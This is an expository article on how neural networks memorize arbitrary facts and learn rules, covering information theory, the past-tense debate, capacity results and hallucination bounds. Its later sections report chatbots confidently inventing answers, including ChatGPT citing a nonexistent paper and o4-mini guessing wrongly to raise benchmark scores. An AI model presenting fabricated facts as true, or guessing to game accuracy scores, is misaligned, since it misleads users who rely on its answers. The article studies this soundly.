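# Arbitrary Facts and Rule-Governed Knowledge in Neural Networks

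## What separates an arbitrary fact from a rule

Neural networks can learn both arbitrary facts and rules. A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact. It can't be worked out from her name or her job, so anyone who wants to know it has to look it up and remember it. Addition follows a rule, and someone who has learned the rule can add two numbers that nobody has added before. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) draws the same contrast, using adding two numbers and naming the capital of France as examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, do both and make mistakes at both. Whether bigger models will stop making those mistakes depends a good deal on which kind of knowledge is involved.

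A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. For each training example, the training algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Researchers hold back other examples as test data, and the test error is the share of these that the trained network gets wrong. Generalization means correct performance on examples that were not in the training data. Memorization means storing information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern provides.

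Held-out test data suit tests of whether a network has learned a rule. They make little sense for birthdays, because a network that was not trained on a person's birthday has only about a 1 in 365 chance of getting it right. The fair way to test stored facts is to check whether the network can reproduce those it was trained on.

### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a way to measure the difference. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits, and identifying one of N takes log2 N. When the possibilities are not equally likely, one with probability P takes log2(1/P) bits, so less likely possibilities take more. The average number of bits, weighted by probability, is the entropy, and no code can use fewer bits on average.

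If every day of a 365-day year is equally likely, one person's birthday takes log2 365, or about 8.5 bits, to record. A list of a million people's birthdays therefore takes about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, and no encoding will shrink it.

Now take the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. As a bare table of answers they cost about 10.7 bits each. (There are a thousand ways to reach 999 and only one way to reach 0, so a good code gives the commoner sums shorter labels.) That makes 10.7 million bits, more than the birthdays. But this program, in the programming language Python, prints every one of them:

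```
for a in range(1000):
 for b in range(1000):print(a+b)
```

The program that generates the table has 54 characters, counting the line break, or 432 bits at eight bits per character. Raising both limits to a million adds only six characters, though the table grows to a trillion entries. Adding a second million people to the list of birthdays, by contrast, would take another 8.5 million bits.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. It also shows by a counting argument that few strings have a pattern that a short program can exploit, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one random string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than itself.

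Most real data mix pattern and accident, so it helps to split the description in two:

L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here D is the data, H is a hypothesis about them, L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to specify whatever the hypothesis leaves open. For the sums, H is the 432-bit program and L(D | H) is zero. For the birthdays, H can contain little more than "any day is equally likely", and the other 8.5 million bits all belong to L(D | H). Moving the list into H would not reduce the total. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, counts a hypothesis as genuine compression only if the two terms total fewer bits than a brute listing of the data. Pure memorization is then the limiting case of no compression, in which the description grows with the number of examples.

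Data are compressible if some description of them takes fewer bits than a full listing. Rule-governed knowledge is compressible in this sense because a short description generates it, including for cases the model has never seen. An arbitrary fact is an association that the model can't work out from anything else it knows, so it must be stored. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make a similar distinction in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their examples of arbitrary facts include who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and their example of a systematic fact is 572 < 120523.

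### Degrees of arbitrariness

Few facts are entirely arbitrary or entirely determined by a rule. Suppose a company's founding year is equally likely to be any of the last 500, so specifying it takes about 9 bits. If the word "Railway" in the name narrows the year to one particular century, that general pattern supplies about 2.3 bits, and the network has to store the other 6.6.

Names give clues to nationality in the same way. Given 200 equally likely countries, it takes 7.6 bits to specify a person's nationality. If the name makes Italy 80 percent likely, it takes only 0.3 bits for an Italian, but about 10 for somebody with that name from any one of the other 199 countries, which is more than if there had been no pattern. The name still saves over five bits on average, but the extra bits for the exceptions have to be stored somewhere.

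How arbitrary a fact is also depends on who is learning it. Most obviously, prior knowledge matters. Someone who knows a woman's birthday has almost nothing left to learn about her twin's. The ability to spot the pattern matters too. Freeborn gives the example of the orbit of Mars, which Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler both studied in the same sky. Brahe had accurate records of where the planet had been and could interpolate between them, but Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

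Computing power sets a harder limit on what an observer can learn. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits that look random. The key and the program are enough to reproduce the string. Assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with a realistic amount of computing time but no key, the string has almost as much entropy as true noise and almost no structure to learn. They add that one could also define the limit by what a given network can learn with a given training procedure, and that definition probably matters most in practice.

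In 2018, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, gave a small example that Freeborn retells. Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. The network had not learned the rule "copy the input", though no rule could be shorter, and a pattern that a network cannot learn is arbitrary for that network.

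### The quarrel over "jumped" and "went"

Before language models existed, researchers were already asking whether a single network can handle both kinds of knowledge, beginning with English verbs. Most verbs form the past tense by a rule (jump, jumped), which speakers easily apply to verbs they have never heard. A minority are irregular (go, went). The natural theory is that speakers use two mechanisms, a rule for the regular verbs and memory for the others.

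Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that did not handle regular and irregular verbs separately. Its input units represented features of the sounds in a verb's stem, its output units represented features of the sounds in the past tense, and an adjustable connection ran from every input to every output. All the connections began at zero. If an output unit stayed off when it should have been on, training slightly strengthened its connections from the active inputs; if it came on wrongly, training weakened them. The network did not contain the instruction "add -ed" anywhere. They compared it to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing against each other, although the wax contains no description of that shape.

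They also wanted to explain why children tend to say "came" correctly at first, then say "comed" for a while, and only later settle on the right forms for both regular and irregular verbs. The network went through a similar sequence.

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that the model could not represent certain words, that it could learn rules found in no human language, and that it failed at its intended task. By their estimate, its strongest response was the correct past tense for only about 67 percent of verbs. Some of its errors were odd, such as "ated" for "ate". The childlike sequence was due in large part to the training schedule, which started with irregular verbs and then added a large number of regular ones. Pinker and Prince concluded that the psychology of language needs rules.

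Much of this turned out to concern one primitive network. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried again with a modern design and 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular. Their network learned nearly all the verbs in its training data, including the irregular ones. On verbs it had never seen, it got about 99 percent of the regular ones right and 28.6 percent of the irregular ones. The second figure is rough, since the test set was a random tenth of the verbs and would have held only about seventeen irregulars. Every error on an irregular verb was a regularization, like "throwed". This is roughly what one would expect of a learner that has a store of exceptions and applies a rule to any verb not in it.

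The success rate was 28.6 percent rather than zero partly because some of the successes were compounds of verbs in the training data, such as "retold". Another was "slung", which follows the pattern of "flung" and "clung". *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* points out that irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing", "ring", "spring" and "grow", "blow", "throw". People also extend these families to new verbs. In a 1958 experiment, adults asked for the past tense of an invented verb, "gling", answered "glang" or "glung" 75 percent of the time. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) cite this result in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* to argue that exceptions share structure with the rule and with each other. For example, "made" still resembles "make" and ends in "d", as regular past tenses do.

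One network can learn both the rule and the exceptions, but it may not learn them the way people do. *Are we there yet?* (2019), a reply to Kirov and Cotterell, found that such networks still match human behavior poorly on individual verbs. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) describes similarly weak agreement for transformers, the design behind today's language models. Seidenberg and Plaut thought it unclear who had won the debate, and Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether their network contained one route or two.

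### The long tail, and what "scale" means

How often a fact appears is a separate question from whether it follows a pattern. "Went" is about as arbitrary as a verb form gets, but it is so common that a learner has many chances to store it. Another arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, may appear on only one web page. Each time a network sees a fact during training is an exposure. A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton, and the many facts that each appear rarely make up the long tail.

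The tail is long because of Zipf's law, by which an item's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. Suppose the most common item appears a million times, the second half a million times, and so on, rounding fractions down. Every item from rank 500,001 to rank 1,000,000 then appears once. These items make up half of all distinct items but under 4 percent of all mentions. With ten times as much text, items that appear once still make up half of the distinct items. Kalai and Vempala note that in data of this kind a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows.

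*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) builds this asymmetry into a mathematical model of text. It represents syntax with a fixed set of parameters, which can be estimated more precisely as the amount of text grows. It represents factual knowledge with a random process in which familiar items recur but new ones keep appearing, however much text there is.

This complicates the claim that scale will fix a model's errors, because "scale" can mean more parameters, more training data or more training compute. The number of parameters determines a network's capacity, which is the most information about its training data that it can store. Experimenters often state capacity in bits per parameter. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is about 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words). Training a model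 with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Scale in this sense does not include extra computation when the finished model answers a question.

Doubling the training compute can allow for a model twice the size, twice as much text, or a second pass over the same text. New text with new sums gives the model more evidence about the same rule of addition. New text mostly adds more people, though, and each new person's birthday takes another 8.5 bits to store, whereas a second pass shows the model every birthday in the data again.

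## Theory: learning a rule and storing its exceptions in one network

Theorists long treated memorization and generalization as conflicting, a view expressed in the slogan "generalization begins where memorization ends", which Farné and colleagues quote. A model that can fit any labels fits nonsense as easily as it fits a pattern, so a perfect score on its training data is no evidence that it has found a pattern. If a model fits the real labels but is too limited to fit arbitrary ones, it has probably learned something true. The classical guarantees of generalization rely on this limit.

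This view became hard to defend once experimenters found that the same networks could fit random labels and also generalize well from real ones. Theorists have since asked whether memorizing ever helps a learner do well on new cases, and whether one set of parameters can store a rule and its exceptions without degrading either.

### Two random labels per weight

The perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Suppose it has to learn P random inputs, each labeled by a coin toss. The labels follow no pattern, so the perceptron can do better than chance on them only by memorizing.

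There are 2^P ways to assign binary labels to P points. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labelings a perceptron with N weights can reproduce. For random points, the fraction equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can reproduce about 99 percent of the labelings of 1,900 points, exactly half of those of 2,000 points, and under 2 percent of those of 2,100. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) defines the capacity as the number of points at which the fraction is one half, which is P = 2N.

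The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in a different way in the late 1980s. She calculated the volume of the weight settings that get every label right. This volume shrinks with each added example and reaches zero at two examples per weight. Her method also handles correlated inputs, for which the capacity is higher but still grows in proportion to N. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) adds that the suitable settings form a convex region, with no separate pockets where training could get stuck, so good training algorithms can reach the limit. Gardner's technique came from statistical physics and was not a rigorous proof. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) later proved that her predictions are exact over part of the range and upper limits elsewhere.

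A perceptron can store two coin-toss labels per weight, and each label contains one bit, so its capacity is two bits per weight. Storing twice as many arbitrary facts therefore takes twice as many weights, whereas a perceptron learning a linear rule needs only its N weights, however many cases the rule covers. A perceptron trained to capacity on random labels predicts the label of a new input no better than chance.

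### Why a long tail rewards memorizing

Gardner's result shows how much capacity memorizing requires. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to use that capacity. It treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles, and assumes that their frequencies have a long tail. A training set of n examples will then contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation.

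Some singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n. Another example from the same subpopulation has a fair chance of appearing in a new sample of n examples, so storing the singleton's label will probably improve accuracy. Other singletons are outliers from subpopulations so rare that the learner will almost never see another example from them. The learner can't tell from one example which kind it has, so it has to store the outliers too, or it will make errors on the subpopulations that are likely to reappear.

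Feldman turned this into a theorem. In its simplest form:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. An item with frequency p has a chance of appearing exactly once that is proportional to p(1 − p)^(n−1), so τ₁ is an average of p that uses those chances as weights:

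τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

If 50,000 items follow Zipf's law and the training set contains 50,000 draws, about 17 percent of the draws are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels and the learner guesses on the singletons, it gets nine in ten of them wrong. That adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the best achievable error of about 15 percent.

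Whether memorization improves accuracy depends on the data. Feldman also proved that if no items have frequencies near 1/n, so that the data consist only of common items and very rare ones, ignoring the singletons barely increases the error. The argument also applies only to labels that the learner can't work out from the rest of the data. He defines memorization of an example as the probability that a model gives the example's label after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the dataset without that example. This difference can be as high as 364/365 for a stranger's birthday, but it is close to zero for a sum once the model has learned addition.

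The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. The learner should store a singleton's label if that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some labels stored this way will be wrong. If many similar examples share a different label, the learner should use that label instead. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorizing errors can hurt performance when a high proportion of labels are wrong.

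Older theory missed the effect because its guarantees had to hold for any item frequencies, including cases where every item seen only once is unlikely to appear again. A learner that used these guarantees to decide how much to memorize would store no items it had seen only once. Feldman gives an example in which half the data come from items with frequency 1/n and half from items with frequency 1/n². A learner that fits only half of its training set in this example does over 13 percentage points worse than the best learner.

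In Feldman's theory, memorizing a photograph of a rare bird helps a network classify other photographs of that bird, and his measurements with Chiyuan Zhang on image datasets support this. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help with new combinations of rare features. A memorized birthday helps only when somebody asks about that person's birthday, so whether it is worth storing depends on how often people will ask.

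### Storing details that turn out to be irrelevant

Feldman's theorem is about memorizing labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) showed that an accurate learner may also have to store nearly everything else about an example, including details irrelevant to the task.

One of their tasks is to sort strings of bits into clusters. Suppose each string has 1,000 bits and there are 1,000 clusters, each of which fixes the values at its own 120 positions. The remaining bits are random. Two strings from the same cluster agree at about 560 positions on average, and two from different clusters at about 500, so comparing whole strings usually identifies the cluster. A learner that knew which positions were fixed would need to store only twenty of them per cluster, because an unrelated string matches all twenty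 only about once in a million. But with a single example of a cluster, the learner can't tell the 120 meaningful bits from the 880 accidental ones, so it has to store all 1,000.

Another task is a simplified version of text prediction. Each subpopulation has its own random string, and a training example shows the beginning of that string, up to a random point. At test time, the learner sees a beginning of some other length and must predict the next bit. Since that bit may be at any position, a learner with one example needs to remember all of it. A language model trained on a single page about somebody is in a similar position, because a user may ask about any detail on the page.

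Brown and colleagues proved that for tasks like these, any learner close to the best achievable accuracy must store a number of bits proportional to n × d, where n is the number of examples and d is the length of each. This holds for every training algorithm and type of model. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial cluster data and recovered, on average, over 97 percent of the singletons' bits using only queries to the trained models.

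More data reduces the amount of arbitrary detail the learner has to store. When there are as many examples as equally common clusters, about 37 percent of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example from their cluster. With twice as many examples, the share falls to about 14 percent. With enough examples of every cluster, the learner can identify which positions stay fixed within each one, discard the details that vary, and store a far smaller model.

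The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for long strings of bits when the learner has only one relevant example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

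### A model with rules and facts

Feldman, like Brown and colleagues, judges a learner by its accuracy on fresh cases and treats memorizing as a means to that end. In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, recalling the facts is itself a goal. The idea came from a conversation Zdeborová had with ChatGPT while preparing a talk in 2025. ChatGPT described a 2022 paper on a mixture of structured and random labels and named its authors, but when she asked for the reference, the paper turned out not to exist. ChatGPT then proposed a model with such a mixture.

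Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A hidden list of d weights, called the teacher, defines the rule. The rule multiplies each number in the input by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and takes the sign as the label. An example gets this label with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise a coin toss decides its label, and the example counts as a fact. The learner sees n labelled examples but does not know which are facts. The setup reduces to Gardner's problem when ε = 1 and to the classic problem of learning a rule from a teacher when ε = 0.

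The researchers measure two errors. The rule error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher. The fact error is the share of randomly labeled training examples whose labels the learner gets wrong. Guessing gives an error of 50 percent on both. A learner that matches the teacher perfectly also has a fact error of 50 percent, because a random label agrees with the rule half the time. A perceptron struggles to learn both the rule and the facts because it has only one weight for each input number, and any change that helps it recall a fact also moves it away from the rule.

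Regularization sets the balance between learning the rule and storing its exceptions. Training minimizes the error on the training labels plus λ times a penalty on large weights, usually called weight decay in neural networks. A large λ keeps the weights small, so the learner follows the overall trend and ignores odd labels. As λ approaches zero, the learner fits as many labels as it can.

### Two numbers that divide the capacity

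A kernel method has more capacity. It keeps all the training inputs and uses a function K to measure how similar a new input is to each of them. It then multiplies each similarity by a trained weight, one per training example, and adds up the results. The kernels considered here are equivalent to a network with an extremely wide hidden layer, in which the connections into that layer are random and fixed and only those out of it learn. The choice of K corresponds to the function that each hidden unit applies to its input, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or erf, which is a smooth S-shaped curve.

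K depends on the overlap ρ between two inputs, which is the average product of their matching numbers. With many dimensions, two different random inputs have an overlap close to 0, and an input's overlap with itself is about 1. As a result, only two numbers describing K affect the errors:

μ₁² = K′(0)  and  μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The number μ₁² is the slope of the similarity function at zero overlap. It determines how strongly the learner responds to the slight overlaps between different inputs, and the learner can generalize the rule from one input to another only through these overlaps. The number μ⋆² is the extra similarity an input has to itself, above what that slope alone would give. It lets the learner correct its answer at one stored input while hardly changing its answers elsewhere. A linear model has μ⋆² = 0.

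When training minimizes the squared error, the penalty that gives the lowest rule error satisfies

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

unless μ⋆² is already larger than the right-hand side, in which case λ should be as close to zero as possible. For the purpose of learning the rule, then, λ and μ⋆² are interchangeable, since both stop the random labels from distorting the learner's estimate of the teacher. They have opposite effects on the facts. Raising λ leaves the facts unlearned, while a kernel with a larger μ⋆² can store them out of the rule's way. If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the learner needs no penalty. It recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel can with this kind of training. If μ⋆² is larger still, it recalls the facts but learns the rule less well.

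Farné and colleagues work through a case with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension. With so little data, no method of any kind can get the rule error below 0.2008. Solving their equations for the squared error gives these figures:

| Learner | μ⋆²/μ₁² | Rule error at best λ | Fact error at best λ | Rule error as λ → 0 | Fact error as λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
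| erf kernel | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Ideal kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

"Best λ" is the value with the lowest rule error. The linear model gets at least a fifth of the facts wrong at either setting. The ReLU kernel is nearly perfect at both learning the rule and recalling the facts. It misses about one fact in eighty at its lowest rule error, and can recall them all with a rule error less than half a percentage point higher.

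With the hinge loss, another common measure of training error, a linear model can fit all its training labels up to about 3.8 examples per weight when ε = 0.1, compared with Gardner's limit of 2 when every label is random. The linear model can therefore recall every fact in this case, but its rule error is then no longer low. The ReLU kernel's best rule error falls to 0.2031. No kernel both recalls every fact and reaches the lowest rule error possible with this loss, though the gap is small.

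All these methods improve more slowly with added data than the best possible method does. Once data are plentiful, a kernel method trained with the squared error needs about four times as much data to halve its error on the rule, while the best possible method needs only twice as much. Calculations suggest that the hinge loss is no better. The known methods that learn the rule at the faster rate can't store the facts, and it is an open question whether any network can do both.

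### Are the facts only label noise?

Training data that follow a rule except for a few random labels are equivalent to noisy data from that rule, which statisticians have studied for a very long time. A random label contradicts the rule half the time, so the data are exactly what one would get by flipping each of the teacher's labels with probability ε/2. Farné and colleagues agree, but say that the learner is scored differently. Work on noisy labels measures only how well the learner recovers the rule, while here it must also reproduce the random labels.

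At the best λ, all four learners in the table have the same rule error, so a researcher who measured only that would call them equally good. But their fact errors range from 24 percent to zero.

Training data doesn't label which exceptions are real and which are typing errors, so a learner that stores every exception stores the errors too. To keep the irregular past tense "went" but not a misprint, the learner needs some other evidence, such as repetition.

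### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Farné and colleagues also tested for the trade-off in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were automobiles with random labels. Kernel methods showed much the same trade-off on these pictures as in the theory, but the numbers did not match exactly. Two kernels with identical values of μ₁ and μ⋆ gave different results, although the theory predicts identical performance.

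The researchers then let networks learn their own features, which the theory does not cover. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 of automobiles. Each network had about 2.7 million parameters and was trained without weight decay. After training, they froze every layer except the last and recalculated that layer exactly for a wide range of penalties, to test whether both the rule and the facts were accessible in the learned features. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and tested the rule on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs.

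With random, untrained features, the penalty that gave the best results on new cats and dogs made the network forget a substantial share of the automobile labels. Training the two-layer network improved both scores but did not entirely remove this trade-off. The trade-off disappeared in the four-layer network, where the final layer that did best on new cats and dogs also returned every automobile label correctly. The researchers saw the same tendency when they applied the penalty to whole networks during training, but several of those runs stopped before they had converged.

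This is good evidence that a network can learn features that serve both purposes. As Farné and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that depth is the cause, because the two networks also differed in other design choices. The test may also be easier than the theoretical problem. All the facts are about automobiles and the rule is about cats and dogs, so recognizing a car is enough to identify where the rule doesn't apply. In the Gaussian version nothing marks an exception, just as nothing in the sound of "go" indicates that its past tense is not "goed". Both networks also had over 400 parameters per picture, so neither was short of capacity.

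### What Gaussian inputs and yes-or-no labels leave out

Gaussian inputs have no clusters or near-duplicates, so there are no families of exceptions like "sing" and "ring", and storing one fact never helps with another. Every fact appears once and counts equally in the score, so there is no long tail. Recall means labelling exactly the same input that appeared in training, whereas someone who asks a language model for a birthday will rarely use the wording of the original page. The rule is also very simple, since it is a single list of weights. Arithmetic and grammar involve many steps or interacting conditions, and a learner can get them partly right in ways that such a list does not allow.

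The kernel calculations assume an unlimited number of hidden units, so they are little help in working out how many parameters a network needs to store a fact. Farné and colleagues also tested networks of limited width. Both errors fell as the width increased and soon approached the kernel values, but perfect recall was possible only above a certain width.

A yes-or-no label holds one bit, while a birthday holds about 8.5, and a learner that has stored nothing still gets half of the labels right by guessing. The learner must also answer yes or no every time, with no option to abstain, so its guess about an input it has never seen looks the same as a fact it has stored.

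## Theory: why arbitrary facts lead to confident errors

Unlike the learners in the Rules-and-Facts model, a language model can abstain by saying "I don't know", but it often answers anyway. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three chatbots gave wrong answers when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of an investment fund. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement that a model presents as true.

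One theory is that models hallucinate because facts are missing from their training data. Another is that they lack the memory to store all the facts that are in the data. Only the second implies that a model could still hallucinate if its training data contained every relevant fact.

### From writing statements to judging them

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A pretrained model gives every possible text a probability, which is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala showed that a well-calibrated model can hallucinate even if the text contains no errors. The 2026 paper extends this result to questions and to models that can abstain.

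The newer proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are false. Half of the test consists of valid statements, as common in the test as in real text, and half consists of false ones chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

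rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes any that it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The second is to reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30 percent of real text, and so 15 percent of the test. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 percent of its own writing also consists of statements with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Only |V| statements are valid, so at such low probabilities they can account for very little of that 30 percent, and nearly all of it must be false.

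For a stranger's birthday, one date is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information about her gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. By the formula, it must therefore write a false date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

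### Spelling, letters and birthdays

Anything that makes statements hard to judge therefore also leads a pretrained model to write false ones. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of statement. Spelling has a pattern that a good model can learn, so it can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings" and rarely misspells. Counting the letters in a word also follows a rule, but language models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters and are poorly suited to the task. Birthdays have no pattern for a model to learn.

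Errors in letter counting come from the model's limitations, and trigram models, an older kind of language model, give a cleaner example. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Suppose it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Its only input in both cases is "out of", so it assigns the same probabilities to the two choices each time. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence solves the problem easily.

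A better model would not help with a birthday that is missing from the data.

### Estimating what the data leave out

A dataset's singletons, the facts that appear in it exactly once, provide an estimate of how much it leaves out. The share of draws that are singletons is approximately the chance that the next draw will be a fact not seen before. Alan Turing devised this method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

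An item with frequency p is absent from a sample of n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so it contributes p(1 − p)^n to the chance that the next draw is new. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it contributes p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected share of singletons in the sample. These contributions differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is nearly 1 for a rare item. Summed over all items, the expected chance of a new item and the expected share of singletons differ by at most 1/n.

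Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons. Then about 20 percent of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model has one chance in 365 of guessing each of these birthdays, so if it always gives a date, it will get about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will make these errors even if it has stored every singleton perfectly, because the errors are about other people. The singletons only indicate how many of those people there are.

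The full theorem for birthdays has some correction terms. With probability at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of singletons and N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model with s = 20 percent, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7 percent, while a hundred million guarantee 18.0 percent. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in its data and picks random dates for everybody else. With a hundred million examples, its error rate would almost certainly be no more than 20.1 percent, so the lower bound can't be much improved.

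The 20 percent is a share of statements, not people. In the earlier Zipf's law example, singletons were half of all distinct items but under 4 percent of mentions, so the bound there would be under 4 percent. The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions that person. If they ask about obscure people more often than that, they will see more errors.

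The names of capital cities appear so often that few if any are singletons, so the bound predicts no errors, and models do rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as library catalogues and their authors' web pages, so few should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, and suggest that the model may be at fault, as with counting letters.

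### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of calibration, in which the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E| should make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. The difference between the two shares is δ.

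Pretraining tends to make δ small. If these statements were too common in the model's writing, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Training should keep making such adjustments until they no longer reduce the loss. A small δ doesn't require any knowledge, though, since a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

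A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never writes a false statement. The bound allows this because the model is badly calibrated. Suppose 90 percent of real responses to a question give a date and the other 10 percent admit ignorance. For a model that always abstains, δ is 0.9, which cancels the rest of the formula. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text isn't enough to prevent hallucinations, since a calibrated model will abstain only as often as these admissions appear in the text. They are also rare in real text, since people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday.

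After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and truthful, which can prevent errors but make the models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models undermines this effort to prevent errors. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong and did not answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite giving far more wrong answers. Models can also adjust how often they abstain according to a penalty for wrong answers stated in the question.

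### Varying the share of singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the predicted link between singletons and hallucinations. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a list based on the one before it. Each list named an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, all from the film database IMDb. The researchers controlled the share of singletons by varying the number of copies of each list. They trained each model on 10,000 lists and used it to generate 10,000 more.

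As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false lists rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 percent. The slope of one half is consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect and not its size.

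They then trained four small language models further on invented biographies, with singletons making up between 15.5 and 99.8 percent of the data. Again, the models hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons. In another experiment, they kept the share of singletons fixed and deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some of the examples. With T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by about 40 percent. The model's accuracy at completing facts when prompted stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

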